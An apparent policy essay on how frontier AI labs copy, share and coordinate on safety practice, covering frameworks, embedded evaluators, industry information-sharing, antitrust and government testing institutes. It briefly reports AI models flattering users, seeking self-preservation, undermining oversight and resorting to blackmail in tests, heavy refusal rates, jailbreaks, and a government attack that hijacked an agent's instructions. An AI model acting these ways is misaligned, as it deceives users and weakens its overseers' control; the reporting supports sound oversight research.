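A typical company could close more than two-thirds of its governance shortfall by adopting arrangements its peers have already written down. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve AI companies said nothing about internal audit of AI risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance shortfall is a problem of adoption, whereas the low ceiling in risk analysis may reflect a lack of methods.

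Some of the missing methods are basic. None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The median score for safeguards against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, was 6%. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do in this area, so a lab that copied every rival would still have no safeguards of this kind to put into operation. Copying could remove only 30% of Anthropic's shortfall, and the rest would need new work.

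The peer ceiling is best read as a limit on how much copying could improve a document. Clauses from different companies may not fit together, and a good clause does not guarantee good practice. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it affected the scores.

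### Learning, or only looking alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in a 1983 paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, why organisations in the same field become alike even when this does not make them work better. They described three pressures. The first is coercion by governments and others with power over the organisation. The second is imitation, in which managers who do not know what works copy an organisation that looks successful. The third is professional norms, which people pick up in training, in professional associations and from colleagues who have worked elsewhere.

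All three could have shaped the safety frameworks. Under California's law on frontier AI, a large developer must publish a framework and may pay up to $1 million for each violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. The early frameworks predate these rules, but a company now has a reason to publish one even if it has learned nothing from its rivals. The prospect of a fine also gives it a reason to promise less.

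Imitation is plausible because in 2023 there was no established way to tell when a model had become too dangerous to release. A company could adopt Anthropic's approach of thresholds and matching safeguards instead of working out its own. Professional norms also played a part. METR proposed this approach and advised Anthropic, and Google DeepMind says it based its thresholds partly on information from industry forums.

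Evidence that one lab has learned from another would have to go beyond a resemblance between their policies. For example, a lab might borrow another's threshold, find in its own tests that the threshold missed something, and publish a corrected version with the reason. That would show outsiders that staff had used the rule. Most revisions come without such an explanation. Stelling and colleagues followed changes at xAI and Google DeepMind and found that several promises had become weaker. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named the internal councils that review its decisions, but later referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Either company may have had a good reason for its changes, but competitors can't learn from that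 reason unless the company shares it.

Practices also spread at different speeds, depending on who passes them on. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), by the sociologists Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve, compares two responses to hostile takeovers. The poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a raider acquires too large a stake, making the takeover very expensive. The golden parachute is a contract that pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover.

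Poison pills spread quickly among large American companies, and a company was more likely to adopt one if its directors also sat on the boards of companies that had. Golden parachutes spread slowly, mostly between companies in the same area. Companies adopted both in response to the same threat, and anyone who read the financial press could learn about either, so access to information does not explain the difference. Davis and Greve link the difference to how legitimate each practice seemed and to whom. Directors could recommend a poison pill to other boards as a way to defend the company. A golden parachute enriched the executives who received it, and its spread seems to have depended more on what nearby companies did than on shared directors.

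American antitrust law restricts competitors from sharing directors, so AI labs depend on other links, such as former colleagues, evaluators and industry bodies. If the comparison holds, the kind of link should matter most for practices that a company cannot adopt just by reading about them. Anyone can read a published threshold, but an evaluator's rights inside a lab depend largely on a private contract, and the people who know what the lab conceded are those who negotiated with it.

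### Measuring risk against competitors

Companies can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one. Some company frameworks let a developer judge its own risk by comparing its model with a rival's. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found such clauses, some explicit and some only implied, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

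The clauses rest on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival has released a model that gives useful advice on biological weapons and has few safeguards. A second lab could argue that its own strict safeguards no longer protect anyone, because a terrorist will use the rival's model instead. By this reasoning, the lab can relax its safeguards without adding much danger.

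Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed with clauses of various kinds in February 2025, and OpenAI did in April. The dates are consistent with copying, but also with six companies responding to the same competition.

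OpenAI added stricter conditions to its version. To relax its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI did take the idea from Anthropic, it improved on it. But a lab that promises to stay slightly more protective than its least careful competitor will still lower its safeguards whenever that competitor does.

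Williams and colleagues object that a lab can seldom know enough to use such a clause properly. It would have to confirm that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, although labs struggle to assess even their own models, and it would have to know the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret. If it misjudged either, it could remove protection that people still needed.

Even with perfect information, the argument holds only for some dangers. It fails for accidents such as bad medical advice, because each additional lab that relaxes its safeguards puts its own users at risk. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double that chance.

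The best argument for the clauses is that safeguards cost money and slow a company down, and a careful lab protects nobody if it loses its customers to a careless one. This reasoning looks odd when applied to aviation. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people. But the airline's regulator can also ground the competitor, and AI labs mostly have no regulator with that power.

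### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic extended this reasoning from safeguards to development. Its original policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever other companies did. The third version removed that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

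Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to make promises while its rivals raced ahead. Stelling and colleagues also mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold would halt a company's main business, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model falls just below it.

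In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work. It also distinguished what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he understood the change but took it as further evidence that society was unprepared for the dangers of AI. He worried that without clear lines, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Williams and colleagues had described the same process four months earlier, warning that many small, individually defensible increases in risk could add up to a large one.

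The critics have the stronger case on one point, which is that a promise to pause only when in the lead offers little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. But Anthropic was probably right that its pause alone would not have stopped anyone else, and no other large lab had made its own restraint so independent of its rivals'. Anthropic also explained itself better than xAI and Google DeepMind did. A 2026 version of Stelling and colleagues' study cites the revision as proof that a company can publish detailed reasons for weakening a commitment. Other labs can now weigh those reasons and use them to justify dropping their own promises.

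### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same almost immediately. Another lab had taken three months to imitate Anthropic's first framework, but Altman only had to repeat a one-sentence promise. The two companies then had to decide which systems the evaluators could enter, whom they could question and what they could publish.

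Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, working through its AI business Faculty, was a questionable choice because Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators argued that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the lab it assesses.

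In mid-October Anthropic went much further, giving six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them.

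Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic now encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike Anthropic, which chose METR, banks do not choose their examiners.

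So far METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic has a lower tier in which evaluators see less but can still publish without permission, and a bottom tier in which they do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier.

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose METR and Apollo Research, along with Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies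 the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

This work is valuable and goes beyond what OpenAI had allowed before, when outside investigators spent six days on its premises after the Hugging Face break-in. But it is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see what staff worry about. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

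thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He welcomes the projects all the same. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

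The number of staff on an approved list matters less if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say to evaluators will probably say less.

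By late November, Anthropic had kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had adopted the name of the practice and part of its substance. Imitating Anthropic was not OpenAI's only motive, since its announcement also linked the programme to the September White House accord, in which the large American developers agreed to independent assessments.

The rules on publication show more sign of real transfer. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks and gave every company zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions, and Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A month later Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a similar arrangement with OpenAI, under which Apollo may publicly explain the limits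 of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

Reuters had reported in October that both labs wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The evaluators seem to have pushed both labs towards similar terms, much as shared directors spread the poison pill from one company to another. The terms have still not fully transferred between the labs. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

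## Private exchange between competing companies

A lab that publishes a new way around its own safeguards also informs people who would misuse it. Private exchange lets the lab warn competitors, whose models may have the same weakness, without making the method public. But what companies learn this way is hard to study, because outsiders rarely find out what the companies told each other or whether anyone acted on it.

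### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how the agreement works. Six companies take part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

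The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks and the planting of harmful examples in training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and here a company might share details of an attacker. The third is capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks or the ability to act autonomously. If a tester at one of the six companies finds a prompt that gets several companies' models to ignore their safeguards, she first has to check that it belongs to one of these categories. The agreement covers her prompt because it is a vulnerability.

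Companies that receive the information may use it only for nine purposes, all restricted to safety and security. They can add the prompt to their evaluations, strengthen their safeguards, check their own systems for the same flaw and train their models to resist it. They can also use the information to detect threats, monitor for misuse, respond to incidents, conduct safety research and write internal safety policies. They may not use it to improve their products, but this rule is hard to enforce when the same training both closes a safety gap and makes a model more useful.

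The Forum also developed legal and technical arrangements to protect the companies' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. It gives few details of these arrangements. It has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a company that misused what it learned.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that it could connect the teams who build technical fixes without overloading them with information they could not use. As a result, the agreement deals with flaws, attackers and capabilities more directly than with release decisions. None of these three categories clearly covers why a lab held back a model or how much evidence its leaders wanted before approving one. A fault in a test environment, like the one that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, also fits poorly because the weakness is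 in the equipment around the model.

### What would show that sharing works

The Forum says that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year. It gives no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It may well be true, since engineers who receive a working jailbreak can test it the same day.

The Forum could help by publishing how many findings each company contributed, how many of them exposed a flaw at another company, and how long the repairs took. It could publish these figures without describing any flaw.

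Better evidence would compare shared jailbreaks with similar unshared ones, because labs update their safeguards all the time and a shared jailbreak might have stopped working anyway. An evaluator that tests several labs could collect similar jailbreaks, note which ones the companies had shared, and retry them all every week. If the shared ones stopped working sooner at the companies that had received them, sharing probably made the difference. Singh and Agrawal's study of recruits used the same kind of comparison. The evaluator would have to report any dangerous jailbreak it was holding back for comparison, which would limit the experiment to minor ones.

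### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange, in which each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. This was closer to the peer reviews in which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. The two companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests and published their findings on the same day in August.

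Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. It concluded that the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3, including Anthropic's, had some tendency to flatter users.

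OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and invented more facts. The companies had accepted different balances between refusing too much and answering wrongly, which is easier to notice when another company runs the test.

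It is hard to find a change that either company made because of the other's results. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5 did better on flattery, invented facts and misuse, but it had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the findings came out. It also already had a reason to work on flattery, because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for automated tests of behaviour. An early version had helped with the tests of OpenAI's models, so other labs could now use part of the method.

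The exercise covered only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the original decisions to release them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they worked together on unreleased models. They also had a commercial reason to keep those models secret.

The companies' cooperation had limits even that summer. Wired reported in August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety evaluations and benchmarking.

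### Why rivals share some findings and keep others

Companies have most reason to cooperate when an outsider threatens all of them. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when a competitor collects the answers without permission.

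A lab can look for unauthorised distillation by checking for unusually large volumes of requests. If it blocks the accounts responsible, the people behind them can turn to another lab's model, but the second lab will recognise them sooner if the first has described what to look for. Sharing this warning does the first lab little harm, since it reveals nothing embarrassing about its own model. It also helps to protect revenue. According to one person familiar with the findings, American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation causes billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

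The labs argue that copying is dangerous as well as expensive, because a copied model may lack the safeguards of the original. That is plausible, but they have not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the exchange, which is better evidence of activity than the Forum's own claim. But this mainly shows that companies will share information that protects their business.

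A lab has much less reason to tell its rivals about its own failures. Suppose a lab finds a flaw that also affects five competitors. Telling them would save each one $1 million but cost the lab $2 million in lost trust and staff time. The six companies together would gain $3 million, but the lab itself would lose money. If each company shared one such finding a year, each would come out $3 million ahead, but a company that kept quiet while the others shared would gain $5 million. These numbers are invented, but any voluntary exchange has this problem when members can't tell what the others are holding back.

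Labs that disclose problems with their models also risk bad publicity. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in an artificial test, many news stories presented it as a problem with Claude. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in models from several other developers. Sharing findings privately avoids headlines, but the records may still come out in a lawsuit. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack among its claims. Because of that lawsuit, lawyers might advise labs to put less in writing.

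The Forum wants rules that prevent this kind of caution. It recommends that taking part in an exchange not by itself trigger a duty to report to the authorities, and that companies discuss near misses and minor incidents through voluntary channels. This makes sense for minor events, but for serious ones it would protect the public only if companies still had to report the event itself, wherever else they had discussed it.

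Companies may also see safety knowledge as part of their competitive advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes, and the interviewees regarded what they had learned about safety as private knowledge that gave their companies an edge. AI labs have a further reason to see elicitation techniques as a competitive advantage, because a technique that works in a dangerous-capability test may also make the model better at paid work.

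### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their possible benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The table applies these principles to the kinds of safety cooperation that Felstead discusses. The details of a particular agreement could change the answer.

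| Type of cooperation | Likely effect on competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks, test methods or accounts of past incidents | Each company still decides for itself what to build and sell | Low |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Competitors learn about coming products | Uncertain |
| Writing common safety standards | The standards could shut out companies that had no say in them | Depends on how open the process is |
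| Agreeing to pause development or cap capability | Customers get fewer or weaker products | High |

Felstead calls a coordinated pause possibly the most practical and useful safety measure available, but he also thinks a court could easily treat it as an agreement to restrict output. He sees a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the other project would probably require an agreement with a competitor, which could break the law.

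Good intentions may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs would face the same difficulty if they argued that competition makes AI unsafe.

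A company can avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also asked Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous development. A pause required by law would not depend on an agreement between companies, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law.

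### Why Amodei asked for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wanted companies to coordinate on how fast they developed AI, and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

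The two men seem to have had different activities in mind. Lehane was defending talks about safety and common standards, which companies in many industries hold. Amodei's proposal also covered the pace of development, which is much closer to an agreement on output. The same distinction applies to the airlines in Lehane's comparison, which may tell each other about a faulty engine but may not agree to run fewer flights.

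On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow down together and say subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. That looks like weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit shows that even publicly supporting a rival's proposal can lead to legal costs.

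OpenAI has since moved closer to the kind of coordination that gave Amodei's lawyers reason to worry. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models until they can better understand and monitor them. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Sam Altman supported the idea, according to Asianet Newsable. If the companies promised each other not to go below a certain perplexity, they would be agreeing to limit the quality of their products. Lehane's assurance in September does not obviously cover such an agreement.

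Uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages exchanges that would probably be legal. Hindustan Times reports that this uncertainty has limited what the companies share about distillation, where they have the most reason to cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead wants the agencies to restore them and add explicit protection for AI safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but a favourable review would not prevent customers from suing.

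An exemption from Congress would give more protection, and Felstead offers two models. The first is a 2015 law that exempts the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, an approach Congress could extend to AI. The second is a law that protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that follow a specific danger sign.

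Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in 2026. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Banks and Schiff proposal covers information sharing, so it would help with jailbreaks and distillation but would not authorise a joint pause.

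Another proposal, from October, would have the government produce guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This sharing also serves both the companies' commercial interests and national security, so it is easier to support than sharing embarrassing failures.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

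Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body to write common rules. The idea became public in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and enforces them with fines or expulsion. Firms that deal with the public must generally join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

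The White House considered a similar regulator for AI that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. The most detailed public account, a Chinese-language article by 李 titled *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, draws on reporting by The Information and attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

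They decided to go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively named the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments and certify independent auditors. If it worked, incident reports would give other labs enough detail to act on. Common testing rules would also make companies' results easier to compare, but they could lead every lab to make the same mistake, as a shared evaluator could.

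SAFA would copy FINRA's form without its main source of authority, which is that a broker who ignores FINRA can lose the right to do business. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that reports about SAFA do not set out its enforcement powers. A lab that disliked a decision might leave. Lehane has said that industry standards should add to mandatory federal safeguards and not replace them, but no such safeguards yet exist to back SAFA up.

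Some people also fear that the largest companies would use the plan to write rules that suit themselves. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. Its organisers do not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, but might apply the standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers could then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. For example, Google could meet a requirement for expensive outside audits more easily than a small company that gives its models away.

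American makers of steel electrical conduit did something similar in 1980, when they recruited some 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper alternative. They won by four votes. The plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company behind the campaign could not claim immunity from antitrust law just because many governments adopted the association's code. SAFA's founders could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers and outside experts real votes and publishing the evidence for each rule.

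The candidates to run or advise SAFA suggest that its founders want some technical credibility. The working group had discussed Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, but had not contacted everyone on its list. As an adviser, Barnes would have a conflict of interest in decisions about certifying METR and would need to stay out of them. Members disagreed about whether SAFA should run its own tests, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work.

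According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding yet another institution. The Forum already exists to improve safety across the industry, so SAFA will need to do something the Forum has not, such as publicly reporting when a company fails to meet a standard. In late September, the three labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027, but they had not settled its leadership, membership or powers.

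### The White House accord

Meta and Nvidia did sign a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026. Under its four voluntary commitments, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team oversee these controls, commission an independent assessment, and send the results to an independent committee of its board. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, finds that the accord goes little further than what the leading labs had already promised.

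*Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the labs' safety campaign, points out that the accord has 308 words and no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also argues that the accord would favour the signatories if Congress turned it into law, because they already have the teams and committees it would require. This argument is weaker for independent assessment, because the disputes over what evaluators may see and publish show that even OpenAI and Anthropic had not fully worked out how to provide it.

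The most important part of the accord for exchange between companies may be a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise could in effect give Amodei the waiver he wanted. It may well make officials less likely to challenge such meetings. But the president cannot change the Sherman Act by signing an accord, and customers could still sue over what the companies agreed at the meetings.

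The labs can't be sure that the FTC would be receptive either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration, so he might be sympathetic to new ones. But he has also described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors by raising the cost of compliance.

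## International forums, government institutes and exchange across borders

All six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement are American or have American owners, so the information they share may not reach labs in Paris, Seoul or Beijing. Governments have tried to widen the exchange through summits, public testing institutes and, since September 2026, talks between the US and China.

A published framework describes what one company intends to do. A forum can also set the same deadline for many companies, and outsiders can use its list of signatories to see who has missed it. If the people who run the tests attend, they can discuss the parts of their work that nobody has written down.

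### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Nine were American, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) and other reports from the summit. The rest came from Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China.

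Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes a separate statement by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union. China did not join it, so the Chinese company, Zhipu AI, went further than its government. The ministers hoped to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any.

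By the Paris summit, each company had to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each company promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model below these thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking the promise.

Ten of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline, counting xAI, which published only a draft. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu missed it. Four more companies had joined by then, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, are among the twelve companies with policies in METR's survey. Eight of the twenty signatories therefore had no framework, including all three from China.

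Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, before the summit, so the idea did not originate there. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit and may have had the event in mind. The best evidence for the summit's influence is that Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025. Some might have written one anyway, but it is hard to explain why six companies in three countries would have finished in the same month without a common deadline.

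A deadline can also produce hurried work. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months but took about six. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded every signatory on a public tracker. Its director, Tyler Johnston, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and asked the companies to follow through, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The summit's list of signatories and deadline made the tracker possible, but the tracker had little power over the companies. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework when Stelling and colleagues scored the others later that year.

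At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had made a vaguer promise to let governments test models before release. Nearly six months later, three of the four had yet to give the British institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). After this agreement in principle, the companies and the institute still had to settle which version of a model the testers would get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

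### How government institutes pass on methods

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States followed with an institute inside its standards agency. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

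Their cyber results differed. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, of which the upgraded model solved 13 and the best earlier model solved 14. The British institute used its own exercises and found the upgraded model somewhat better than its predecessors. The two findings are compatible because the institutes used different tasks and the one-exercise difference on Cybench means very little. With 40 exercises, the standard error of such a score is about seven percentage points. If only one institute had tested the model, readers of its results might have drawn too firm a conclusion about whether hacking skill had improved.

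Government testers can also find faults that a lab has missed. In July 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent's instructions, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is stronger evidence of learning than a matching clause in a policy, because OpenAI identified both the source of the lesson and the repair. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself, and it lacks some of the details other developers would need to check their own products for the same combination.

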